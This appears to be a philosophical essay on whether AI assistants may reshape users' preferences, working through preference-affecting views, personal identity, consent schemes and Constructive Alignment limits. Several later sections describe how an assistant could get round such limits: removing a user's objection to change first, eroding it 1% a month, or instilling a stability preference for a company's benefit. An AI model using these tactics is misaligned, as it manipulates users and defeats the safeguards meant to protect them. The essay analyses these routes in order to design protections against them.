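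Arneson himself drew a different conclusion about involuntary change. He wrote that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. This would follow if the two lives were too different to compare. His conclusion defeats the argument for the pill, but it also gives us no reason to stop somebody from slipping one into the friend's coffee, so a ban on shaping needs some other justification.

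It is harder to say exactly which preferences count. If only a person's current preferences count, the assistant must ignore changes that it can predict would happen anyway, such as a teenager's future interest in having a pension. Suppose we instead count the preferences a person would have if we did nothing. Then we seem to have no reason to warn Arneson when he is about to eat the pill because he thinks it is a sweet, since without a warning he will soon have the preferences the pill gives him, and they will be satisfied.

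Some defenders count only the preferences that will exist whatever we decide. This handles both cases, since the teenager will want a pension either way and Arneson already loves Sam. But very few future preferences are like that. Ada's choice of music teacher will affect what music she likes in a year, so on this version neither set of later tastes counts, and the view comes close to counting only her present ones. On another version, we judge each outcome by the preferences people would have in it. The violin year is then best by the preferences Ada would have after it, and the video year may also be best by the preferences she would have after that. If the view allows the assistant to choose any outcome that passes this test, it doesn't protect her.

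Critics also point out that creating new preferences is sometimes plainly good. Parents help their children find new interests, and few people regret that they didn't marry the first person they fell in love with. A defender can say that these changes serve preferences the person already has, such as a wish to be happy, or existing dispositions, such as a child's capacity to enjoy music. This reply is plausible for the child, but like Bostrom's explanations of the future parent, it can be made to fit almost any change. For example, a video company could claim, perhaps correctly, that Ada was always disposed to enjoy short videos.

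A compromise would count the satisfactions that come from the new preferences but require them to exceed the losses by some margin. This allows beneficial changes, but over a long enough life the new satisfactions could add up to exceed any fixed margin, just as they could outweigh any fixed penalty for changing preferences.

### Is a stability preference still needed?

If a preference-affecting view is right, Ada's love of the violin is enough reason for her assistant to leave her alone, without considering her stability preference. The argument then depends much less on the sixth premise, because the stability preference has no new satisfactions to outweigh.

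A preference-affecting view doesn't replace the stability preference in every case. Tomas still needs a stability preference to object to an AI that would secure his clean river and then remove his interest in it, because nothing is wrong with that on a preference-affecting view. The view is also neutral about making Ada enjoy practising scales, apart from any effect on her playing. If she has always wished she enjoyed them, that second-order preference gives the assistant a reason to help.

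If created preferences never count, the misery Derek would feel as a poet is irrelevant, and the AI should push him to become one. Many defenders of the view therefore make it asymmetric, so that creating a satisfied preference does no good but creating a frustrated one does harm. The AI then has to weigh Derek's future aversion against his present ambition, and it may decide to leave him alone. The asymmetric view would also count against shaping that leaves people with cravings they can't satisfy, but it would give no extra protection to Ada, whose new preference would be easy to satisfy.

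Preference-affecting views also rely on a premise much like the fifth, because they still count Ada's love of the violin after she has lost it. They give a principled reason why her December preference shouldn't cancel her January one, since the assistant would have created the later one. But someone who thinks a preference matters only while a person has it can reject that reason without contradicting himself, and Ada's own preferences can't show that he is wrong.

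### Earlier and later selves

So far the argument has treated Ada in January and Ada in December as the same person with different preferences. Parfit thought such descriptions could be misleading. He began *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) by observing that most of us believe any future person must be either us or someone else. He compared identity over time with being a person as opposed to a mere animal, which we might take to consist in having properties, such as rationality, that come in degrees. On his view, identity likewise consists in psychological and physical continuity, and the psychological connections between a person now and a person later can be strong or weak. Where they are weak, Parfit argued, past commitments bind the later person less.

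On this view, if the assistant changes Ada drastically, she loses some of her claim in January to govern what happens in December, because she is only loosely connected to the woman who will live through it. But for the same reason, that woman's satisfactions are less clearly a benefit to the Ada whom the assistant is supposed to be serving in January. If the change is small, Ada has more authority in January to refuse it but less to complain about.

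In one of Parfit's best-known examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals plans to give the peasants the land he expects to inherit. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might regard her promise as made to the young man, so that his later self couldn't release her from it. If so, an earlier self can have authority over a later one, but that authority comes from a promise. Ada's assistant could make her a similar promise in January. Without one, it would need some other reason to side with her earlier self.

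In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how a person should decide when her values have changed or will change. In one of his cases, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to following her own direction, and conservation work suits that balance. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. In another case, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it will raise her literary standards, so if she writes it she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't she will wish she had. She therefore can't decide by asking which choice she will later approve of.

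Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has recently lost all interest in it and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Most people would tell her to study physics. Ada's love of the violin can still count even if Blandine's lost wish does not, because the assistant is deciding before Ada's preferences change, while Blandine is deciding after hers have. Going by what each woman wants at the time of the decision favours physics for Blandine and the violin for Ada.

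Pettigrew thinks a person should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and decide by a weighted average of what those selves value. In an article for the London School of Economics, he compares the self who makes the decision to the head of an academic department. She may give some extra weight to her own projects, but she also has duties to the colleagues who held the post before her and to those who will hold it next.

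Suppose January Ada's preferences have weight α and those of whichever Ada exists in December have weight 1 − α. The video year is worth 10 to January Ada and 90 to the December Ada it would produce, for a weighted average of 90 − 80α. The violin year is worth 60 to both. The assistant should then choose the violin if α is more than 0.375, which seems a modest privilege for the current Ada. But the choice depends heavily on how one sets the weights. If each year's Ada had equal weight, the assistant would choose the violin over two years (α = 1/2) but the video over three (α = 1/3), by about 63 to 60.

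Preference shaping also differs from the department case because the assistant can choose which future Ada joins the collective, and it can choose one who is very easily pleased. A head of department has to respect the colleagues who will come after her, but she normally doesn't create them. If scores can't exceed 100, January Ada still prevails whenever α is above 0.444, however contented December Ada is. If scores have no ceiling, a sufficiently contented December Ada will prevail at any α below 1, so the only rule that always protects January Ada is one that gives her standpoint full authority.

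## What protects people who do not object to being changed?

Ada's neighbour Karim loves the violin as much as she does but, unlike her, has no preference about whether his preferences change. His *w* is zero, so an assistant that adds up points compares 60 with 90 and gives him a taste for short videos. Nobody knows how many people are like Karim, since most respondents in the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed didn't mention influence. A preference-affecting view would still protect his love of the violin, but anyone who rejects that view needs another reason not to change him.

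### Why someone might not object

A baby would rather be held than put down, but she has no preference about that preference. *Dynamics of Freedom* reads Frankfurt as holding that infants lack second-order desires because they can't yet reason. But Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, may reason very well about how to get what he wants. Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons, and thought some adults might be too. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, explains that an addict acts wantonly if he forms no second-order volition about his addiction, so a man could be a wanton about cigarettes but not about his marriage.

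A wanton could still have a stability preference, because someone without second-order volitions can have other second-order desires. But someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him probably won't care if an AI adds another.

Many adults have never thought about whether they mind having their preferences changed, and some would decide that they do if someone asked. Others have thought about it and are indifferent. A man who likes whatever the radio plays may know that his taste follows the playlist and not care who chooses the songs.

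Small children are a harder case, because many of their preferences don't exist yet. A preference-affecting view can protect a four-year-old's love of drawing, but if she has no taste in music, an AI that gives her one doesn't replace an existing preference. Her preferences will also change whatever anyone does, so neither an AI nor a parent could follow an instruction to leave them as they are.

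### People who want to change

Some people want their preferences to change. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) distinguishes two ways to change them. In self-cultivation, a person already appreciates the value of the preference she is trying to acquire. For example, she wants to be healthier, so she joins a gym and expects to start liking exercise. In aspiration, she tries to acquire a value she can't yet fully see. A student who signs up for a classical music course may suspect there is something to love in the music without being able to say what.

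A general ban would stop an AI from helping either of them. The woman at the gym has a second-order preference, which the AI should respect according to the internal argument. In her case, then, the first two premises count against the conclusion.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that several technical proposals could block welcome preference changes along with unwelcome ones, because a system can't tell them apart just by working out what caused them. One proposal has a recommender system serve the user's baseline preferences, as natural shifts reward does. Another penalises the system for shifting preferences in ways that random recommendations wouldn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. The two argue that stopping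 him from acquiring the taste would also be bad for him, and that such a system could trap users in preferences they don't want.

Callard's aspirant, a student who wants to love classical music, raises a deeper problem for an AI limited to people's actual preferences. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues against the view that a person has only the reasons she could reach by reasoning soundly from her current desires. On Callard's account, learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying values one already has. The AI can take the student's wish into account, but if Callard is right, that wish doesn't fully explain why the student has reason to keep trying.

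Callard also reverses the fifth premise, because the aspirant judges her efforts by the person she is trying to become. On Callard's account, teachers and friends assist the aspirant's own work and don't replace it. Ada wasn't trying to become anything when the clips arrived, so a video company can't use this account to defend what it did to her.

### Asking before changing someone

Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent. If a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences, it could first prompt her to say whether she was comfortable with the change. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about its effect on them. They also suggest that the system show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who has watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether she really likes them.

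The question would have to cover enough time. No single clip makes Ada prefer videos to the violin, so if the assistant asks about one clip at a time, she can truthfully answer that she doesn't mind. It would have to tell her that by December she'll probably have lost interest in playing. The wording matters as well. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often assemble a preference while answering a question about it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. An assistant that scores higher when people agree could learn to phrase its questions accordingly. (Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might also change what people want to want, and then ask.)

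Even an honest forecast may leave a person unsure what she is agreeing to. Doctors face this problem with psychedelic-assisted therapy, because preliminary evidence suggests that it can change patients' values and personalities. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* argues that patients can't give informed consent to this part of the treatment in the usual sense, because they can't know who they might be afterwards. A review, *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, also finds that unpredictable long-term changes make it harder to tell patients what to expect. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough, because they know that they want to leave their present state and that the therapy is an effective way to do so.

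Villiger's reply works for a man who hates that he dislikes exercise, but less well for Karim, who is happy with his preferences. Karim could still agree to the change, but he would be guessing about a later self he has no particular wish to become.

### A ban, an opt-out and an opt-in

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, each person has an assistant that could change what they want. Fifty-five oppose the change, 25 are indifferent and 20 want it. A uniform ban forbids the change for everyone. A ban with an opt-out covers everyone except those who waive it, and a ban with an opt-in covers only those who ask for it.

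Some people who should change the setting won't get round to it or will never find it. Let *p* be the share who do change it. The uniform ban gives 55 people what they want, the opt-out gives 55 + 20*p*, and the opt-in gives 20 + 55*p*.

| Rule | People who get what they want if everyone acts | If 60% act | The 25 indifferent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ban | 55 | 55 | Protected |
| Ban with opt-out | 75 | 67 | Protected |
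| Ban with opt-in | 75 | 53 | Unprotected |

The opt-out is ahead of the opt-in by 35(1 − *p*), so it does better whenever some people fail to act. It is ahead because more people oppose the change than want it. If 20 opposed it and 55 wanted it, the opt-in would be ahead by the same amount. If everyone acts, the two rules differ only in what happens to people who don't mind either way.

A uniform ban never does better than the opt-out in these figures, but that result depends on people waiving their protection only when they want to. A company could require the waiver as a condition of using its service or hide it in the small print. If 60% act, the opt-out lets 12 people have a change they want, so the uniform ban does better if more than 12 of the 55 opponents sign the waiver by mistake or under pressure.

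The figures also count people without measuring how strongly they feel. This matters less than usual, because each assistant can follow its own user's wishes. The 20 can have their change, however badly they want it, without taking anything from the 55. A feed that a whole family watches couldn't follow each person's wishes separately.

A single waiver for all preference shaping would be too broad, though. The man who wants to like exercise hasn't agreed to be made to like gambling. A sensible waiver would have to specify the change, so it would need the kind of question that Ashton and Franklin propose.

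### What to presume about people who say nothing

A ban that people can opt out of protects those who stay silent, and one reason to protect them is that their silence is ambiguous. Suppose that of 100 people, 55 oppose being changed, 25 are indifferent, and 20 want it. If 60% of those who want the change opt out of the ban, 88 people stay silent, including eight who want the change. An assistant that can't tell the silent people apart, and considers only what they prefer about being changed, should leave them all alone unless the eight want the change about seven times as strongly as the 55 oppose it.

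This is still an internal ground, because the presumption is only a guess about what people prefer. It protects Karim because he seems like someone who objects. But an assistant with enough information about him to choose his clips may also have enough to show that he doesn't care, and then the presumption no longer protects him. Protecting him anyway would need a different justification, such as the view that people should develop their own tastes.

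A presumption against changing children's preferences needs a baseline to measure change against. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI to how they would develop under some baseline. The AI must keep the gap between the two below one limit at every point in time, and the sum of the gaps below another. They suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. An AI tutor could then change a child's interests about as much as a good human tutor would, plus whatever margin the limits allowed.

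They acknowledge that choosing the baseline and the limits involves normative commitments, and say that comparing a person with how she would have developed without the AI isn't enough if she is already heading towards something harmful, such as addiction. An internal ground can't justify choosing the human tutor by saying that good teaching benefits children, because it needs somebody who prefers the human tutor and the baby has no such preference.

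### Hidden desires

Perhaps Karim does object, and nobody has noticed. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) uses this idea to defend the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare. In an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests and become one, or she can take a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. The theory seems to imply that she should be neutral between the two options.

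Yu replies that Faith probably has other desires that the story leaves out. She may want to keep the desires central to who she is, to avoid having her psychology changed artificially, or to live a meaningful life. These desires can be dispositions. A person who would recoil whenever she thought about being changed already wants not to be changed, even if she has never thought about it. Many people who have never considered the matter may therefore have a stability preference.

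Suppose Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, and her hidden desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut scores 5 + 3 = 8, while taking the pill scores 5 − 3 = 2. If the pill would also give her a new desire, with a strength of 3, to be rid of her old ambition, taking it scores 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 and she should still refuse. If the new desire has a strength of 6, taking the pill scores 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 and she should be neutral again.

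Yu accepts this last result but suggests that self-respect might still give Faith a strong reason to take her commitments seriously. An error theorist can use that reason only if Faith wants self-respect. An assistant that could choose the strength of the new desire could also easily reach 6.

Hidden desires are an internal ground because people actually have them. But Yu accepts that they can't protect someone who lacks them. Yu compares a Faith with no hidden desires to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily be made to want vanilla and get that. Yu thinks both should be neutral about the change. If Faith wanted to lose the desires at the centre of her identity, Yu thinks she should take the pill. In *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* (2025), Yu argues that even depressed people who seem to have no desires plausibly have some. This suggests that people want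 more than they appear to, but someone can have many hidden desires and still have none about being changed.

Yu's explanation should also make us less confident that Karim must, deep down, mind being changed. According to Yu, readers think Faith should refuse the pill partly because they imagine what they would want in her place and assume she wants it too. We may be making the same assumption about Karim.

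It isn't clear that a desire to avoid artificial change would cover changes caused by an AI assistant either. Yu contrasts coming to love classical music because friends play it with coming to love it because of a drug. A recommender system that keeps suggesting classical music falls somewhere between the two, and Yu leaves open what counts as artificial.

### What people would want, and what others want for them

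An AI could instead follow what Karim would want if he thought carefully about being changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly proposes that an AI should follow legitimate changes in a user's moral preferences and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones. It argues that people would trust an AI more if it followed the preference they considered ideal. If Karim wants the assistant to go by his considered view, the ground is still internal. If he doesn't, the assistant would be replacing his actual preferences with hypothetical ones, but the first premise mentions only actual preferences.

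Somebody would also have to decide what counts as careful thought, and Karim might think very carefully and still not care. Whether a two-year-old would object after careful thought has no clear answer, because we would have to ask the adult she becomes, and her opinions will depend on what shapes her before then, possibly including the AI.

Most children have parents who object on their behalf. If a mother doesn't want an app to put her son off drawing, an AI that serves everyone's preferences has to count her wish. This argument relies only on preferences that people have, but it protects the boy only as long as his mother objects. If she wants the app to make him despise the family next door, her preference counts in favour of shaping his preferences. A child whose parents don't care gets no protection from them.

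Other people's preferences could protect Karim in the same way. Suppose each of the 55 opponents also minds, by one point, when an assistant changes somebody else. Changing Karim then subtracts 55 points and adds 30, so his assistant leaves him alone. But the same 55 points count against changing the man who wants to like exercise, so his assistant must refuse him unless the change is worth more than 55 points to him. And if most people wanted a religious minority to give up its faith, adding up preferences could favour changing the believers.

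### Does self-determination protect everyone?

The AI researcher Nora Ammann looks at how a change happens rather than whether the person minds. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. An AI can therefore wrong people by causing illegitimate change or by preventing legitimate change. She presented the same argument at a 2023 workshop as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

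For Ammann, whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on which values the person ends up with. Her provisional test is how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplies one video about it after another. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate, and Finley's a mixture of the two.

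Her account of how an AI could prevent legitimate change draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. When people express a value as a number, they tend to stop noticing whatever the number leaves out. Students who concentrate on their grades may lose sight of their curiosity. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a fixed list of a person's tastes could similarly keep that person from discovering anything really new. A strict ban on preference shaping could make this worse, because the safest way for an assistant to avoid changing Ada's tastes is to offer her only what she already likes.

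Ammann's test doesn't depend on what Karim and Finley want, so it applies to them even though neither minds being changed. She defends self-determination with ideas from political philosophy, including freedom from arbitrary power and arguments from Kant, Rawls and Mill. She uses Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should therefore keep the ability to change their minds. An error theorist can accept this as good advice for anyone who wants to avoid such mistakes, but can't say that an AI wrongs Karim by taking away a freedom Karim doesn't care about.

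An error theorist could still treat self-determination as a preference-change preference that many people have, a wish to be in charge of how they change. Daniel and the woman at the gym seem to have this wish. But it is an internal ground only for people who have it, and Karim doesn't.

Small children are a problem for the test even if self-determination is objectively valuable. They can't direct their own upbringing, so a strict version of the test would make nearly all of it illegitimate. For example, a parent who takes a tablet away from a two-year-old has usually decided what is good for the child, who may want the tablet more than anything else. Ammann calls her account a starting point and names parenting and education as cases to apply it to next.

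## What if the preference for stability is itself shaped?

Suppose Ada objects to having her preferences changed, and her assistant works on that objection first. All spring it recommends stories about people who became happier when they let old ambitions go, and by June she no longer minds what happens to her tastes. Then it starts using the clips to change them. Ashton and Franklin proposed that recommender systems respect people's second-order preferences, but admitted that a system could change those preferences first and then "legitimately" change the others. They left open how easy this would be. Second-order preferences are probably harder to shift. Walking past a burger restaurant may change what a woman wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too.

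### Removing the objection first

Ada prefers the violin to videos (L₁, for level 1), and she prefers that nobody change that preference (L₂). L₂ is only about L₁. When the assistant removes L₂ in June, it leaves L₁ as it was, so it hasn't yet done what Ada objected to. It does that in July, when it removes L₁, but by then she has stopped objecting. Her love of the violin still counts as a preference about her evenings, but the weight *w* that her stability preference added is gone, so the assistant is back to comparing 60 with 90.

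If Ada also had L₃, a preference that nobody change L₂, the assistant would frustrate L₃ by changing L₂ in June. So it would remove L₃ in May, when nothing protected it. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels, but each one adds only one step for the assistant. If there are *n* levels and each protects only the one below it, nothing protects level *n*, so the assistant can start there and work down.

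People's actual higher-order preferences may help even less. Franklin and colleagues give the desire to be consistent in one's ethics as an example of a third-order preference. An unwilling addict with a similar desire for consistency could satisfy that desire either by losing his craving or by coming to welcome it.

The trick works only if the assistant judges each change by the preferences Ada has at the moment of the change. In January, she wanted nobody to change L₁ at any time, including July. By that standard, the plan is as bad in two steps as in one, because both remove L₁. Even in June, removing L₂ makes her more likely to lose the violin, which she still loves. The fifth premise therefore rules out the plan, provided the assistant applies it to the plan as a whole.

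But nobody has to plan the whole sequence. A meditation app might leave Ada more relaxed about change, and a video company that had never heard of the app might find her in July without a stability preference. If each company goes by the preferences she has when it arrives, neither frustrates a stability preference, and she still ends the year watching videos.

### A preference that covers itself

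Ada could close the gap by preferring that nobody change any of her preferences, including this one. Removing that preference would itself frustrate it, so the assistant could not make even the first change without harm.

A preference for stability that includes itself doesn't lead to a contradiction, unlike the paradoxical desires that Skow discusses. The philosopher Keith Lehrer used a self-including preference to explain free choice. In *Freedom, Preference and Autonomy*, Lehrer (1997) argued that an autonomous preference makes a person the author of that preference. The University of Arizona's *Ultimate Freedom*, a page about one of his books, describes a "power preference" that "loops back on to itself" and explains a person's choice. But a preference can explain a choice without protecting itself from change.

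We don't know whether ordinary people want their preferences left unchanged, including that preference itself. Researchers have barely surveyed them about whether an AI may change what they want, let alone whether it may change their objection to that. Most people would probably recoil from a plan to drug them so that they wouldn't mind being robbed. On Yu's view of hidden desires, that reaction is a sign that they already prefer not to be changed in this way, but they may be recoiling from the robbery instead.

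A different case would distinguish a derived preference for stability from a final one. Suppose a doctor could remove Ada's objection to being changed and guarantee that nobody would ever change anything else about her. If she didn't mind, her wish to keep the objection was derived from her wish to keep the violin, which the guarantee would already protect. If she still refused, she would have a final preference for keeping the objection itself. Many people would probably not mind losing theirs.

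The part of the objection that covers its own removal also has to be strong enough. Suppose that for Ada, losing her love of the violin would be a 40-point loss because she objects to it, but losing that objection, considered by itself, would be only a 5-point loss. Removing her love of the violin directly gains 30 points and loses 40, so the assistant won't do it. But an assistant that scores each change by the preferences she has at the time can remove the objection first, losing 5 points, and then remove her love of the violin, gaining 30 and losing none. To prevent this, she would have to count losing the objection as a loss of more than 30 points.

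### One per cent a month

An assistant can also weaken Ada's stability preference so gradually that no single step seems worth objecting to. If the preference loses 1% of its remaining strength each month, about 30% is left after ten years (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30).

The protection fails long before then. If *w* starts at 40, it drops below 30 in the 29th month, and from then on the assistant can change all her other preferences at once. A self-including preference has the same weakness. It counts against every monthly loss, but the first loss is only 0.4 points, and each loss slightly weakens her objection to the next.

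Ada might object to the total instead. She would then have to compare herself with who she was in January, not last month. Even a yearly comparison could miss the change, because 1% a month comes to about 11% a year, and a rule that allowed a loss of up to 15% in any year would let the assistant continue indefinitely.

The total doesn't show what caused the change, either. Kanwal and Tran review research on how preferences shift with age. Adolescents care more about novelty and peer approval, while older adults care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. Ada's attitude to change could fall by 70% in ten years without any AI influence. To work out how much of the fall the assistant caused, we would need an estimate of how she would have changed without it.

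### Stability made to order

Some people prefer stability because of influences that came before any ban. A man whose parents raised him in a closed religious community, where doubt was a sin, may dread any change in what he cares about. The internal argument counts this dread because he has it, and the first premise makes no exception for preferences formed in troubling ways. Several philosophers have objected that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements about herself as much as her everyday decisions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports.

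An AI could also produce a stability preference deliberately. Suppose a video company gives Ada a taste for its clips and a strong wish to stay as she is. A rival assistant that respects her wishes now has to leave that taste alone. The company's own assistant also scores higher if it aims at satisfied preferences, because a wish to stay the same is easy to satisfy. The assistant only has to leave her as she is. If the new wish is worth 20 points to Ada in December, the video plan scores 110 instead of 90. So an assistant that has made someone easy to please has a reason to make her dislike change as well, even though that dislike was supposed to prevent shaping.

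A general ban on preference shaping would forbid it even when the designers mean well. For example, designers worried about Karim, who doesn't mind being changed, might think of protecting him by giving him a preference for stability, but that would be preference shaping too.

### Answers and approval

Asking people what they want can change what they want, both through the wording of the question and through the act of choosing an answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as most people's attitude to being changed by an AI probably is. A woman who ticks a box marked "keep my tastes as they are" may start to care more about keeping them because she ticked it, whereas ticking a box that allowed changes might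 have made her more relaxed about change. Either way, the company would record her answer as a preference she already had.

Researchers could reduce the problem by varying the wording and order of the questions and trusting only the answers that stay the same. But an assistant that gains from a particular answer has little incentive to do this.

A changed person's approval is also doubtful evidence that the change was good for her. Suppose Ada is glad in December that she gave up the violin, but the shaping made her approval 95% likely whether or not the change served what she cared about in January. Her approval then doesn't help us tell whether the change served those concerns. Careful reflection may not help either. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, points out that a mind-controller can leave his victim able to examine herself but place the new values at the centre of her identity, so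 that she usually judges other parts of her life by them and seldom judges the values themselves.

Kanwal and Tran nevertheless include later approval among their conditions for an acceptable AI. Let τ be the whole course of events up to time *T*, and θ_T the preferences the person has at the end. The AI meets the condition if

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D_refl is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. This condition has a sensible purpose, which is to rule out momentary pleasures that people later regret. But it judges everything from her final preferences, as final reward does, so a year that left Ada contented with videos would pass easily. The result also depends on *T*, since someone who approves in December may have regrets by March.

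### Fixing a date

One repair is to use the stability preference a person had on a fixed date, such as the day before she got the assistant. The assistant then couldn't get around the ban by removing her objection or by changing her preferences slowly, because the comparison would always be with that date. A stability preference that an AI instilled later wouldn't count, and neither would approval she gave afterwards.

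The drawback is that the date becomes less relevant over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises methods that treat a set of values as a static target, because people's values shift as cultures, generations and circumstances change. If Ada got her assistant at fifteen, it would still be protecting her teenage attitude to change when she was forty. Updating the date every year would avoid this, but would allow the 1% monthly loss again. Any date also protects whatever attitudes people had at the time, including the dread that the man from the religious community acquired as a child.

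Some people want an assistant to follow the preferences they had at a particular time. A recovering gambler, for example, may want his assistant to go by what he wanted before his first bet. Most people have no such wish, so their stability preferences can't settle which date to use. In January Ada wants to keep her January preferences, and in December she may want to keep her December ones. Even the gambler's choice of date is a preference he has today, so an assistant that obeys it is still treating today's preferences as decisive. If a casino had reached him first, it might have persuaded him to choose a later date.

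### Asking how the preference arose

Another repair counts a stability preference only if it came about in an acceptable way. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind for desires in general, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out in order to criticise it. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
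2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

This test deals well with much of what an assistant might do. If Ada had noticed in April what the stories about old ambitions were doing to her, she would have resisted, so her new indifference doesn't count. The same is true if the assistant spread the change over ten years, as long as she considers the whole process and not just one month of it.

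The test is harder to apply to upbringing. We can't sensibly ask whether the man from the religious community would have resisted at age five, and if we ask him now, his upbringing will influence his answer. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, his reply to Mele, Christman (1993) accepted that hypothetical tests are difficult because irrelevant accidents could affect what the person would have done. He also accepted that someone may judge a desire and its origin differently. For example, he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of his "crotchety old teacher".

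Christman later changed the test. As Weimer describes the new version, a desire is autonomous only if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on it at length in light of how she came by it. This suits an internal ground better because it relies on her own reaction. Weimer objects that the reaction depends on her present state of mind. He imagines psychological twins, two people with exactly similar minds, one of whom grew up in the ordinary way while the other was brainwashed. The twins might still react differently, since they would be reflecting on different histories, but only if their shared outlook includes some objection to brainwashing, which a careful brainwasher would leave out.

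Mele has proposed conditions that directly concern how a value arose. On an account that Weimer discusses, a value isn't authentically a person's own if it arose in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life and she is now practically unable to get rid of it. An instilled preference for stability could easily fit this description, since it gives her a reason not to try to get rid of it. A taste for videos might not fit if she would lose it after a month without her phone.

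Weimer thinks a value is autonomous only if the person can also reconsider it when circumstances call for it, however she came by it. Martin Luther may have been unable to give up his reforming beliefs and still have held them autonomously. But Weimer would doubt this if Luther couldn't have taken in good evidence that the biblical passages he relied on were forgeries. A stability preference so strong that a person can't even consider reasons for changing is among those that offer the most protection against an AI, but by this standard it isn't autonomous, even if she formed it freely.

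Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a narrower claim about when people are responsible for what they do. He considers a kind woman who has worked hard on her character but wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, because manipulators changed her overnight without her consent. Mele argues that she isn't responsible for acting on the new values if three things are true. For years, her old values, which she was responsible for having, ruled out even wanting to act that way. The change was recent, sudden and radical. It also left her either unable to resist or able to resist only by drawing on other implanted values. If an assistant changed Ada's preferences over ten years, the change wouldn't be sudden, so Mele's condition wouldn't protect her. The slow change isn't therefore acceptable, since Mele offers only one way in which a person's history can remove responsibility.

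Small children fall outside it too, because they don't have long-standing values. Mele imagines manipulators making a little rascal kind overnight, and he doubts that the boy is responsible for being kind the next morning. The philosopher Michael McKenna answers that the values children start with are "just dumb luck" anyway. If McKenna is right, we have no reason to discount a child's first stability preference because of its origin, even if it came from an AI tutor.

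Frankfurt rejected historical conditions altogether. If a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it fits well with the rest of his mind, Frankfurt wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He was discussing moral responsibility, but a similar point applies to an error theorist who relies on the internal argument. If the AI must satisfy the preferences people actually have, those include instilled preferences.

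People's own preferences can supply part of a history condition, because a preference-change preference is itself such a condition. If Ada still objects to hidden steering in December, she has her own reason to disown the tastes it gave her. But Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual requirements for an ideal preference, such as rational reflection, full information and freedom from pressure, are themselves second-order preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in more emotional moments. Christman's demand for rational reflection would therefore rest on people's own preferences only if they share it. If the man from the religious community believes that children should get their values by obeying their parents, his dread of change meets his own condition.

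### Limiting how far an AI may move someone

The limits that Kanwal and Tran propose for an AI tutor are part of a broader approach they call Constructive Alignment, and they apply whatever the person says about them. If θ_t stands for the person's preferences at time *t*, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the baseline policy, the gap from the baseline is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where E means the expected value and *d* is a measure of distance. The AI may follow π only if

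Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every *t*, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*.

Here δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any time, and *B* is a budget for all the gaps added together.

Suppose θ is a single number, the strength of Ada's stability preference, which starts at 100 and would stay there under the baseline. Let δ_max, the largest gap from the baseline allowed in any month, be 10, and let *B*, the budget for the sum of the monthly gaps, be 100. An assistant that weakens the preference by 1% a month opens a gap of 9.6 by month 10 and must then stop, because the gap in month 11 would be 10.5. By then the gaps add up to about 53. If the assistant holds her preference at that level, each month adds another 9.6, and the total passes 100 in month 15. To stay within the budget, it has to let her preference recover. Continuing the 1% loss for ten years would have needed a budget of about 5,060.

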